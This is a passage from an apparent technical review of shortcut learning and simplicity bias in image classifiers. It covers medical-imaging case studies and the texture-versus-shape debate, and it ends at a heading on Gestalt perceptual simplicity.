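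Networks trained at a single site also lost accuracy elsewhere. One trained at Mount Sinai fell from 0.802 to 0.717 on NIH X-rays, and one trained at the NIH fell from 0.750 to 0.695 on Mount Sinai X-rays. Neither network's score changed significantly on Indiana X-rays, but the Indiana data contained only 39 positive cases, so a moderate loss would have been hard to detect.

The researchers trained another network to identify the hospital from the X-rays, and it was right for more than 99.9% of those from Mount Sinai and the NIH. It used the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark left and right, but it could also identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% confidence. A network also identified which Mount Sinai department had taken a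 portable X-ray, with no errors in more than 6,000 test images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common among ward patients than emergency department patients. The same problem could therefore occur with data from a single hospital.

A network can identify the hospital, but the pneumonia network may not have done so. To test this, Zech and colleagues created five training cohorts, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but varied how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

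| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC on the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from those hospitals. This is strong evidence that the network used the hospital as a cue, because the experiment changed how well the hospital predicted the diagnosis without changing the kind of image. The decline in Indiana is less certain because the 95% confidence intervals for the balanced cohort (0.645 to 0.819) and the cohort in the last row (0.552 to 0.730) overlap.

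### COVID-19 radiographs

In 2020, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 accurately from chest X-rays. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this setup with two datasets. The first combined 408 positive X-rays from scientific publications and websites with 112,120 negative X-rays from the NIH. The second used positive and negative X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, but still from separate collections.

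A DenseNet-121 trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from it but lost half of its predictive performance on the second. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did well on their own dataset and poorly on the other, so taking the training images from a single region did not solve the problem.

The researchers tested other explanations for the loss. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on features from a pretrained network, did no better at the new site. The published X-rays might also have shown more obvious disease than the Spanish ones, whose labels came from laboratory tests. But the loss persisted when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

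To find the cues, they first made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to an answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted left-right markers, arrows and the edges of the image. They then trained a generative network to turn negative X-rays into ones that looked positive, and the reverse. The network changed the cloudiness of the lungs, which is a genuine sign of disease, but also the markers and the image borders.

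The third step tested the cues that the first two had suggested. The researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This reduced the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the positive image by a factor of nearly 280 and raised them for the negative image by a factor of about a million. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and few or none had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive X-rays, also raised the odds far more than random patches did. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the cues can have a large effect, but not how often the cues determine the classifier's prediction.

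Testing a network at a new hospital can miss some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and the direction an X-ray was taken from, at hospitals they had not trained on. If either is correlated with COVID-19 at both sites, a network can use it and still pass the external test. The researchers therefore concluded that only a minority of their network's performance came from signs of disease, which is a reasonable inference, though they did not measure the share directly.

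### Infrared images of tissue

The networks in the X-ray studies used cues unrelated to the disease, but those in *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) relied too heavily on a medically relevant one. The study compared two kinds of image of the same prostate tissue. One was an ordinary colour picture of tissue stained with haematoxylin and eosin, the dyes pathologists use most. The other recorded how strongly each point absorbed infrared light in ten wavelength bands, which depends on the proteins, nucleic acids, fats and other molecules there.

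The tissue came from 14 patients. The researchers cut the images into 9,639 tiles, of which 31% contained tumour, and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch to detect it. They repeated this with 15 random divisions of the patients into training and test groups.

| Training images | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stained tissue | 90.1% | 83.9% |
| Infrared | 87.6% | 76.4% |
| Stained images generated from infrared | 89.5% | 83.2% |

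The infrared networks did worse, although the infrared images contained enough information to do better. To show that the information was there, the researchers trained a translation network to turn infrared images into imitations of stained ones. At test time, the translation network received only the infrared image, so it could not add information about the particular tissue shown. A classifier trained on the imitations nearly matched one trained on real stained images.

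The researchers then tested which features the networks used. They distorted colour by randomly shifting each channel, texture by blurring, and shape by shuffling blocks of the image, and measured how much the networks' predictions changed. For the infrared networks, 79% of the total change came from colour, which here means the infrared spectrum, 20% from shape and 1% from texture. For the stained images, each of the three accounted for more than 20%. The exact percentages depend on how strong each distortion was, so the comparison between the two kinds of image is more informative than either set of figures alone.

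A retraining test gave clearer evidence. The researchers averaged each tile into a single spectrum, which removed all spatial detail, and trained new networks on the result. Accuracy fell by more than 20 percentage points for stained images but by less than half a point for infrared ones. Infrared networks trained on full images gave the same answer as those trained on averaged ones 84% of the time. Full images raised training accuracy by about five points, so the networks had learned some spatial patterns, but these did not help with new patients.

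Oh and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias. A network can use the spectrum directly from the input, and the spectrum alone was enough to classify 82.6% of the training tiles. Once a network had learned to use the spectrum, few errors remained to drive the learning of tissue structure, which is close to gradient starvation. The colours of stained tissue fit the labels less well, so networks trained on stained tissue also had to learn shapes and textures. Consistent with this account, these networks depended less on colour for tiles that were hard to learn, while the infrared networks depended on the spectrum for both easy and hard tiles.

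The researchers also trained a separate network on each infrared band. The more useful a band's average value was for finding tumours, the less its network responded to fine spatial detail. However, the bands may differ in how much useful spatial detail they contain, so this correlation does not prove that the spectrum suppressed spatial learning.

Because they relied on the spectrum, the infrared networks were much worse at detecting tumours that filled only a small part of a tile, as one would expect of a method that averages over the tile. They also based their answers on areas without tumour more often than the networks for stained tissue did. Compressing the ten bands to three left accuracy between 68.5% and 74.3%, so the number of channels was not the cause.

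Several things limit how far the result generalizes. The labels came from stained images, which may have favoured the networks trained on those images. There were few patients, and the 95% confidence intervals for the two test accuracies overlap slightly. Training lasted 1,000 steps of 64 tiles, or between nine and ten passes through the training set, and the networks might have learned more tissue structure with longer training. The paper also cites a study by O'Leary and colleagues in which spatial context did improve infrared classification of prostate tissue. That study labelled individual pixels instead of whole tiles, which gives a network far more labels to learn from.

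### Measuring the complexity of features inside a network

Oh and colleagues could call the spectrum simple because a network can use it without combining pixels. For most features of a photograph, researchers need a way to measure complexity. Fel and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, developed one for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

They first extracted features from the network's internal activity rather than treating each neuron as a feature, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Each feature has a value for every image, and its complexity depends on how hard that value is to calculate from the pixels.

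Ordinary information theory can't measure this difficulty because mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another, doesn't account for the calculation needed to extract it. An image completely determines the value of every feature, so by this measure a patch of blue and the outline of a dog would be equally easy to find. Similarly, an encrypted photograph contains exactly the same information as the original, because anyone with the key can recover it, but it is useless to someone who can only do simple calculations.

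Fel and colleagues therefore used V-information, which counts only the information that a chosen family of decoders can extract. It measures how much better such a decoder predicts a feature with the image than without it. A feature is simple if a weak decoder can predict it well, and complex if only a more powerful one can.

The score is computed for one feature at a time, so it does not define a simple feature as one that a network prefers. However, it depends on the choice of decoders.

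### Which layers carry a shortcut

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, used real photographs to study which layers of a network are responsible for a shortcut. They blended handwritten digits into the corners of CIFAR-10 images, matched birds with backgrounds in Waterbirds, and selected photographs of celebrities so that hair colour was correlated with gender. For each dataset, they made a clean version, in which the unwanted cue carried no information about the label, and a skewed version, in which it usually predicted the label.

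They divided each network into six blocks of layers. In one type of test, they trained a network on clean data alongside a second network that shared its early blocks but whose later blocks learned from skewed data. They also did the reverse, training the early blocks on skewed data and the later blocks on clean data. Training the networks together gives every block the same number of updates and lets it adapt gradually to its neighbours.

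Suppose a fully clean network misclassifies 2% of clean test images and a fully skewed one misclassifies 18%, so the shortcut adds 16 points of error. If a network with clean early blocks and skewed later blocks misclassifies 6%, keeping the early blocks clean has avoided 12 of those points. The researchers call this contribution "spurious feature encoding", because skewed early blocks make the shortcut available to the later ones. If a network with skewed early blocks and clean later blocks misclassifies 4%, the early blocks account for 2 points of "core feature forgetting", because the later blocks could not recover the lost accuracy even with clean data.

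Tsoy and Konstantinov applied this to four architectures pretrained on ImageNet. No single block explained the whole effect. The early and middle blocks contributed most of the encoding, but its location depended on the cue. Blocks two to four of the six contributed most of the encoding for the digit in the corner, while the fifth contributed about 60% for the link between hair colour and gender. This makes sense if a network needs more computational steps to recognise a person's gender than a digit in a fixed place.

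Between 67% and 88% of the forgetting was in the last block, a single linear layer. This means that training only that layer on clean data, on top of blocks that had learned from skewed data, would recover most of the lost accuracy. "Forgetting" is therefore a misleading word, because the core features must still have been present in the earlier layers, and the last layer was not using them properly. This may be less true of networks trained from scratch, since pretraining on ImageNet had probably supplied many of the core features in advance.

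To validate the measurements, the researchers froze particular blocks or changed their learning rate or weight decay (a penalty on large weights), then tested whether encoding and forgetting predicted how much the shortcut weakened. A statistical model based mainly on these two measurements explained between 32% and 54% of the variation when they froze blocks or changed the learning rate, but 7% or less when they changed weight decay. The measurements are therefore only a partial guide to removing the shortcut.

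### An automated search for dependencies

All of these methods need a person to decide which cues to look for. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) instead used an agent built on a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent receives a vision model and a target such as "teddy bear". It proposes an attribute that might affect the model's score, generates or edits images to vary that attribute, and reads the scores. It repeats this until it can draw a conclusion, for example that the model scores teddy bears higher in educational settings.

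The agent then has to test its conclusion on new images. Another copy of the language model writes two sets of image descriptions, one with the target and the attribute and one with the target alone, and an image generator turns them into pictures. If the vision model's scores for the two sets do not differ enough, the agent studies the exceptions and starts again. In the teddy bear example, pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest, so the agent changed its hypothesis from educational settings to contact with a child. It can repeat the process up to ten times but usually stops after two to four.

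Li and colleagues validated the agent on 130 artificial models whose dependencies they knew. Each combined an object detector with a second model that checked for an attribute, such as a beach behind a bird, and lowered the score if the attribute was missing. The agent's descriptions predicted the models' scores better after each round of testing, and better than descriptions from earlier methods that did not check their conclusions. But even for strong dependencies, a language model judging which description was closer to the truth chose the agent's in only about 60% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

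The agent also had trouble with models that needed only one of two attributes. It found both attributes in one of five such models, probably because it stopped after finding the first, compared with four of five models that required both together. This is a serious limitation because real classifiers often have several cues that can substitute for one another.

When the agent was applied to existing models, it reported that CLIP recognised teachers partly by classroom backgrounds and scientists by traditional laboratories, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on pedestrian crossings to detect pedestrians. Relying on crossings would be worrying in a car, because people also cross elsewhere. The finding about scientists is harder to judge, since nothing about a person's appearance makes them a scientist and the setting may be the best evidence in the picture. The results also depend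 on the image generator, which may change other things when it changes the background.

### Separating simplicity from correlation

Several of these studies give good evidence that a classifier uses a cue, but not that it uses the cue because it is simple. In the pneumonia data, the hospital alone separated patients with and without pneumonia better than the network did within either hospital, where knowing the hospital could not help. The hospital was therefore a better predictor than anything the network had found in the lungs, so a learner with no preference for simple rules would have used it too. The same is true of the first COVID-19 dataset, because the source of an X-ray predicted the label perfectly, whereas some infected patients have no visible signs in their lungs.

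The infrared study comes closer to demonstrating simplicity bias, because the networks learned a worse predictor even though the same images contained a better one. But the translation network that revealed the better predictor was trained on matching stained images, which provide much more guidance than a single label per tile. With labels from so few patients, an ideal learner of the kind that Marty and colleagues describe might also choose the simpler rule, in which case the preference for simplicity would not be specific to neural networks.

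To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change how easily a network can extract a cue without changing how well the cue predicts the label. Hermann and colleagues did something similar when they reduced the area and colour of the backgrounds in Waterbirds. Zech and colleagues instead changed how well the hospital predicted pneumonia while leaving the hospital just as easy to recognise, so their experiment shows the effect of correlation.

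The missing experiment could be based on their cohorts. If 9% of the Mount Sinai patients and 1% of the NIH patients have pneumonia, ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of about 0.71. At 9.9% and 0.1%, it gives about 0.76. The network reached 0.739 in the balanced cohort, where the hospital was no help, so rates of about 9.5% and 0.5% would make the hospital and the lungs roughly equal as predictors. The researchers would then make two versions of these X-rays, one in which the hospital is easy to recognise and one in which it is hard. They would have to confirm that a network trained only to identify the hospital could still do so in the hard version, because otherwise the hospital would also be a weaker predictor there. They would then train identical networks on the two versions and test both on X-rays in which the hospital and the diagnosis are unrelated.

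If the networks relied on the hospital equally in both versions, correlation would be enough to explain the shortcut. If they relied on it much less when it was hard to recognise, ease of extraction would be part of the cause. Hiding the hospital would be difficult in practice because most regions of the X-rays reveal it. Researchers could instead use X-rays from a single scanner and add a mark that is either easy or difficult to recognise. The mark would again be a planted cue, but it would compete with the signs of a real disease.

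## Tests that set shape against texture

A photograph of a cat shows both the cat's outline and its fur, so a classifier that labels it correctly could be using either. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. A ResNet-50 labelled that picture "Indian elephant" with 64% confidence. Results like this led to the claim that convolutional networks have a texture bias, which is one of the best-known claims about how they differ from people.

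The paper defines shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including contours inside its outline. It defines texture as a region whose statistics stay the same from place to place. A picture filled with bottles therefore counts as a texture, even though a single bottle is a shape.

### The cue-conflict experiment

The researchers collected 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories. The categories were five animals (cats, dogs, bears, elephants and birds), five vehicles (cars, trucks, bicycles, boats and airplanes) and six everyday objects (chairs, ovens, clocks, bottles, knives and keyboards). The researchers also collected 48 texture pictures, three per category. Animal textures were usually patches of skin or fur, and textures for manufactured objects often showed many copies of the object side by side. The researchers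 kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly.

They then used style transfer, which redraws one picture with the local patterns of another. They made five images for each of the 256 combinations of shape and texture categories, or 1,280 in all. Their analysis left out the 80 images in which the two categories were the same.

Ten people took the test in a dark laboratory. Each image appeared for 200 or 300 milliseconds (the paper gives both figures), followed by 200 milliseconds of visual noise. The researchers added the noise to limit further processing in the brain and make the comparison with networks fairer. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. They were told to choose the object they saw and that there was no right or wrong answer. The networks had learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the researchers mapped the networks'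 answers to the same 16 categories.

The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Deeper networks also favoured texture, and so did a network trained on a different collection of photographs.

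The researchers had first tried simpler tests, using silhouettes and line drawings. Networks did much worse than people on these, but this could have been because the networks had never seen such images in training. Cue-conflict images look more like photographs, which reduces this problem.

### What the shape-bias score hides

Suppose a network is tested on 1,000 cue-conflict images and gives 200 shape answers, 300 texture answers and 500 answers that match neither. Its shape bias is 200 / (200 + 300), or 40%. The score excludes the 500 answers that match neither, so a network that gave 400 shape answers and 600 texture answers would also get 40%.

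*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, using images that combine the shape of one category with the texture of another. When the networks could choose only among the test's own categories, an average of 20% of their answers matched the shape and 30% matched the texture. When they could give any ImageNet label, the averages fell to 4% and 21%. Calculated from these averages, shape's share of the answers that matched either cue is 40% in the first case and 16% in the second, so the measured preference depends heavily on which answers the researcher allows.

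A higher shape-bias score also doesn't always mean that a network recognises shape better. Kim and colleagues compressed ResNets by storing their numbers with fewer bits, from 32 down to 2. The networks' shape bias on the cue-conflict test rose even as they got worse at classifying ordinary photographs. The researchers then measured the responses to shape and texture separately and found that both had weakened. The networks probably lost their ability to recognise texture faster than their ability to recognise shape.

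Papers that use the same formula may still report different numbers. For example, the 2025 paper *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* calculates a score for each category and reports the median. If three equally common categories scored 10%, 20% and 90%, the median would be 20% but the pooled score could be 40%.

### Objections to the images and the buttons

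Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) argue in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* that the design of the cue-conflict test pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape.

One objection to these tests is that the texture cue contains more than texture. Style transfer also carries over colours and pieces of contour, so a boat drawn with "chair texture" may contain recognisable parts of chairs. As evidence of this mixing, Kim and colleagues found that networks that did well on the texture cues also tended to do well on some images that contained only shape. A texture answer is therefore hard to interpret, because the network may have recognised part of an object.

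The texture also covered the background, while the shape occupied only part of the image. A convolutional network combines evidence from every position, so the texture had an advantage unrelated to any bias in the network. Good evidence supports this objection. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background texture raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training them on stylised images did. Geirhos and colleagues had also run a control experiment in which the texture filled only the object's silhouette, and the networks' texture bias was weaker there too. They considered those images harder to interpret because shape and texture were less clearly distinct.

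Burgert and colleagues' remaining objection is that the icons on the response screen were silhouettes, which may have encouraged people to match shapes. This could have raised people's shape bias somewhat, but it probably doesn't explain most of the gap. In another control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues told people to ignore the shape and click on the texture category. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports that their shape bias fell only to about 70%. Those people saw the same icons, though, so a better test would repeat the experiment with written labels. Burgert and colleagues used written labels, but with different images, so they did not measure how much the icons mattered.

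Kim and colleagues add that many of the images are unclear. They asked 88 people to identify the cues and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures. Some of the human shape bias may therefore come from people being unable to identify the textures. Geirhos and colleagues had acknowledged that a substantial share of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

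### Removing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with suppression. They took ordinary photographs, weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained:

retained accuracy = accuracy on altered images / accuracy on original images.

They used 50 photographs from each of the same 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. To suppress texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations but preserves strong edges. To suppress global shape, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also disrupted local shape. They converted the image to greyscale to remove colour.

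Twenty people took part, and each saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds. They could also answer "not clear".

| Observer | Without texture | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 93% | 95% | 65% | 97% |
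| EfficientNet (convolutional) | 89% | 87% | 24% | 99% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 92% | 93% | 64% | 98% |
| Swin (vision transformer) | 91% | 92% | 71% | 94% |
| CLIP with a vision transformer | 95% | 96% | 76% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost far more accuracy without local shape than without texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have no inherent texture bias and depend mainly on local shape.

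Modern training raised the ResNet-50's retained accuracy without local shape from 28% to 62%, with no change to the architecture. The modern recipe made 600 passes through the data instead of 100 and altered the training images in many more ways. The improvement agrees with earlier work, cited in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), which suggested that data and augmentation can matter as much as architecture. Architecture or size may still matter, since EfficientNet and some other convolutional networks remained very sensitive to shuffling despite elaborate training. The basic vision transformer did about as well as the modern ResNet-50, which gives little support to the idea that transformers are inherently better at using shape. CLIP came closest to people in every condition except the removal of colour, where EfficientNet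 was very slightly closer.

The scoring rule affects the size of these gaps. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the right category a probability above 50%. When they accepted the most probable category instead, the standard ResNet-50's accuracy without local shape rose from 28% to 36%, and ConvNeXtV2's rose from 65% to 75%, almost as high as people's. The order of the networks' weaknesses stayed the same.

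### How much the suppression results prove

Suppression also has problems, because no filter removes one feature and leaves the rest intact. Burgert and colleagues checked their methods with measures of fine detail (for texture) and edges (for shape). With settings close to those in the main experiment, the bilateral filter left about 52% of the texture measure and 80% of the shape measure. Shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left all of the texture measure but only 18% of the shape measure. The shuffling therefore removed more shape than the filter removed texture, which may explain some of the difference between the networks' results of 80% and 28%. Those results can't establish that a network needs local shape more than texture. Comparing observers in the same condition is safer.

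Shuffling also creates straight edges where the pieces meet. To measure their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the same edges over unshuffled photographs. With an 8 by 8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 54% with the edges alone and 7% with shuffled pieces, so the edges did a lot of damage by themselves but don't explain the whole drop. ConvNeXtV2 scored 91% with the edges alone and 35% with shuffling. The modern recipe for the ResNet-50 includes pasting rectangles from one image into another and erasing random rectangles, so, as the researchers point out, part of its advantage may come from familiarity with such edges.

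More fundamentally, the two tests measure different things. The cue-conflict test measures which cue determines the answer when the two disagree, and suppression measures how much the network depends on a cue when they agree. Suppose a network adds up evidence for each animal, and in a photograph of a cat, the fur contributes 3 units to "cat" and the outline contributes 2. If a filter removes the fur, "cat" still has 2 units and no other animal has any, so the network answers correctly. If elephant skin replaces the fur, "elephant" outscores "cat" by 3 units to 2. A network that treated every image this way would have a shape bias of 0% but keep all of its accuracy when texture is removed.

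Burgert and colleagues' suppression results contradict the conclusion that older networks recognise ordinary objects by texture and make little use of shape. If a network used only texture, shuffling the pieces should have reduced its accuracy only slightly. The results do not refute the narrower finding that these networks favoured texture when the cues conflicted, although the group's objections to the images, particularly the one about the background, weaken it. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses both kinds of test on the same networks, which is a sensible way to avoid confusing the two.

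Part of the dispute is about definitions. Geirhos and colleagues allowed a texture to contain small shapes, such as the individual bottles in a crowd of bottles. Burgert and colleagues would count the contours of those bottles as local shape. A network that recognises a cat by its eyes and ears could be said to use local shape, because it relies on those parts, or texture, because it ignores how they are arranged.

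Kim and colleagues tried to avoid both sets of problems by showing networks pictures that contain only shape or only texture. They scored each response by the correct label's rank among all the labels, giving 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/100 for hundredth. A ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. This supports Burgert and colleagues, but the score is near 0.5 partly because the researchers picked ten categories with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures, aiming to make the two cues equally recognisable.

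### Photographs, medical images and remote sensing

Researchers can apply suppression to any collection of images, whereas the cue-conflict test needs categories with recognisable shapes and textures. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on five collections of ordinary photographs, five of medical images and five of pictures taken from above, such as satellite images. They used the same basic training procedure and rescaled accuracy so that 0 was the score expected from guessing and 1 was the score on the original images.

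On ordinary photographs, disrupting local shape reduced the networks' performance the most. In ImageNet, 88% of the 1,000 classes depended more on local shape than on texture, so the result there was not due to a few unusual classes. Corn, guacamole, stone wall and zebra, which all have distinctive surfaces, were among the classes that depended unusually little on local shape.

Colour mattered more in medical images, especially those of stained tissue, blood cells and skin. Chest X-rays were the exception because they have no colour to remove. Removing texture reduced accuracy much more on remote sensing images than on photographs, while shuffling reduced it less. Many remote sensing classes, such as farmland and residential areas, are repeating patterns with no characteristic outline.

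Because the architecture was the same throughout, these differences probably come from the images and labels. The differences also make it hard to call texture a shortcut in general. In their later review, Geirhos and colleagues describe texture as a useful attribute of an object that becomes a problem when a network treats it as the whole definition, but texture may be most of what defines a field in a satellite image.

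### Large vision-language and generative models

The networks in the original experiment are now very old. Larger models have generally scored higher on the cue-conflict test, and some have matched human scores.

| Model | Shape bias | Year of study |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 2018 |
| ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet | 22% | 2018 |
| CLIP, 80 wordings per category | 57% | 2023 |
| CLIP, one wording per category | 80% | 2023 |
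| ViT-22B, a very large vision transformer | 87% | 2023 |
| Parti, an image generator | 92% | 2023 |
| Stable Diffusion, an image generator | 93% | 2023 |
| Imagen, an image generator | 99% | 2023 |
| Vision-language models that answer questions | 53–74% | 2024 |

The 2023 figures come from *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2023), which used image generators as classifiers. These models normally turn a description into a picture. For Imagen and Stable Diffusion, the researchers added random noise to the test image and had the model remove it sixteen times, each time with a description of a different category, such as "a bad photo of a cat". They took the category whose reconstruction came closest to the test image as the model's answer.

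This procedure may favour shape. The reconstructions usually lacked texture, and Jaini and colleagues suggest that removing noise directs a model towards the coarse structure of the image. Imagen also received the images at only 64 by 64 pixels, which must have removed some fine detail. A ResNet-50 trained and tested on images with similar noise reached a shape bias of 78%, although its accuracy across a set of difficult images fell from 56% to 43%. The 99% score therefore reflects both Imagen and the method used to get answers from it. The CLIP scores also depend on the test method, since rewording the categories moved the score by 23 points.

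Gavrikov and colleagues tested models that combine an image network with a large language model. They asked each model to choose which of the 16 categories best described the image, or to write a short caption. Most models favored shape, with an average of about 62% for the multiple-choice question and 64% for captions. Much of the selection between shape and texture seems to happen in the language model. In LLaVA-NeXT 7B, the two most probable answers included both the shape and the texture in only 17.7% of cases, even though comparisons with the image networks suggested that information about both cues was available.

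The wording of the question mattered here as well. Gavrikov and colleagues searched for effective instructions and moved one model's shape bias between 49% and 72% with little effect on its accuracy. They ran the search on the test images themselves, so the result doesn't show that the same instructions would work on other images. The commercial systems they tested, such as GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, date from 2023. Much more capable systems have since replaced them, and these percentages may not apply to the replacements.

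Studies from 2026 found similar results, but mostly in smaller or openly available models. In March, Kim and colleagues reported that three versions of OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, preferred shape on their new test. So did DINOv2, which learns from images without text. On the original cue-conflict images, only one of the three OpenCLIP versions showed a clear preference. In May, *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that generative models favour shape more than traditional convolutional networks do, with large differences between categories. In October, *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reported that adding language guidance made image networks favour shape more on a cue-conflict test made from small ImageNet pictures.

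### Whether texture is simpler than shape

Texture bias is often given as an example of simplicity bias. Geirhos and colleagues suggested the connection in 2018, when they compared reliance on texture to Occam's razor and asked why a network should learn much else if textures are sufficient. They did not measure whether texture was simpler than shape.

Some measurements suggest that texture isn't simpler than shape for a network. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, shape was easier to decode than texture both before and after training. Their textures and shapes were artificial, so the order could be different for fur and the outlines of animals. Scimeca and colleagues did not include texture in their estimates of complexity. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) found that a network favoured a low-level cue over symbols, which took it many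 more passes through the data to learn. That fits the idea that networks rely on whatever they learn sooner, but recognising a symbol is a different task from recognising the outline of a cat. Texture also isn't simple in the sense used in the theorems about linear features, because extracting either shape or texture from pixels takes non-linear computation, as Geirhos and colleagues note in their 2020 review.

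The results that Geirhos and colleagues reported for BagNets are better evidence that local patterns are predictive. A BagNet can only use small patches of an image and cannot relate distant parts to one another. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, the correct ImageNet class was among the network's top five guesses for 70.0% of images. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the figure was 86.4%, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. A network could therefore learn to use local patterns because they help it classify ImageNet images, even if it has no bias towards simple rules. The patches can contain colour and bits of contour as well as texture, so the results do not show how predictive texture is by itself.

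Texture was also highly available in the cue-conflict images, because it covered the whole picture. Shape bias rose when researchers masked the background, which is direct evidence that this coverage affected the score. It is less clear how available texture is in ordinary photographs, where fur covers only the animal and the background has other textures.

Predictivity and availability could therefore explain much of the texture bias in older networks, even if texture is not a simpler cue than shape. Researchers could help settle this by measuring how hard it is to learn texture alone and shape alone, as Marty and colleagues did for colours and watermarks.

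## Tests of overall form and perceptual grouping

When Burgert and colleagues shuffled large pieces of photographs, people and a modern ResNet-50 kept nearly all their accuracy. An observer doesn't need an object's overall form if its eyes, wheels or handles are still visible. To test whether networks can use overall form, researchers need images in which the parts alone don't give the answer. Psychologists have made such images for about a century to study how people organise a picture into objects. Their leading explanation is that people see the simplest organisation that fits the picture, which is the second meaning of "the simplest interpretation".

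### Simplicity as a principle of human perception

The Gestalt psychologists described the conditions under which people see separate elements as a group. *A feedforward mechanism for human-like contour integration* (Doshi, Konkle and Alvarez, 2025) lists proximity, similarity, connectedness, continuity, parallelism, closure and symmetry. Dots close together look like a cluster. Line fragments that follow a smooth curve look like one line, and fragments that almost enclose a region look like the outline of a figure. The law of Prägnanz was supposed to explain all of these effects, but it came with no way to measure how good an organisation is, so a psychologist could call whatever people saw the best organisation.

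In 1953 the American psychologists Julian Hochberg and Edward McAlister proposed a measure. They argued that people are more likely to see an organisation if it takes less information to specify than the alternatives do. They tested this with drawings of a wire cube from different angles, each of which a person can see either as a solid cube or as a flat pattern. The cube is the same object in every drawing, so the cost of describing it hardly changes. The cost of describing the flat pattern does change:

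| Description | Line segments | Corners or junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Solid cube | 12 | 8 |
| Flat pattern, cube drawn from an ordinary angle | 16 | 10 |
| Flat pattern, cube drawn with one corner directly in front of the opposite corner | 12 | 7 |

From an ordinary angle, some edges cross in the drawing, which creates extra segments and junctions. When one corner is directly in front of the opposite corner, the drawing becomes a regular hexagon with six spokes. People saw the hexagon as flat far more often than the ordinary drawing, as the measure predicts.

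From the late 1960s, the Dutch psychologist Emanuel Leeuwenberg developed a more general method called structural information theory. It treats a figure as a series of drawing instructions, shortens the series wherever it contains repetition, symmetry or alternation, and counts the values that remain. Drawing a square takes four sides and four turns, but these reduce to one length and one angle, repeated four times. An irregular four-sided figure has no repeated lengths or angles, so all eight values remain.

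The same reasoning applies to the drawing of a square overlapping a disc. A complete disc can be described by its radius alone. Describing a disc with a notch also requires values for the notch's sides and corners, so the theory predicts that people will see a complete disc behind the square, and they normally do. But the prediction depends on which regularities the code can use. If psychologists choose those regularities to match what people report, the theory becomes circular in the same way as the claim that networks learn whatever is easy for them.

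### The simplest scene or the likeliest one

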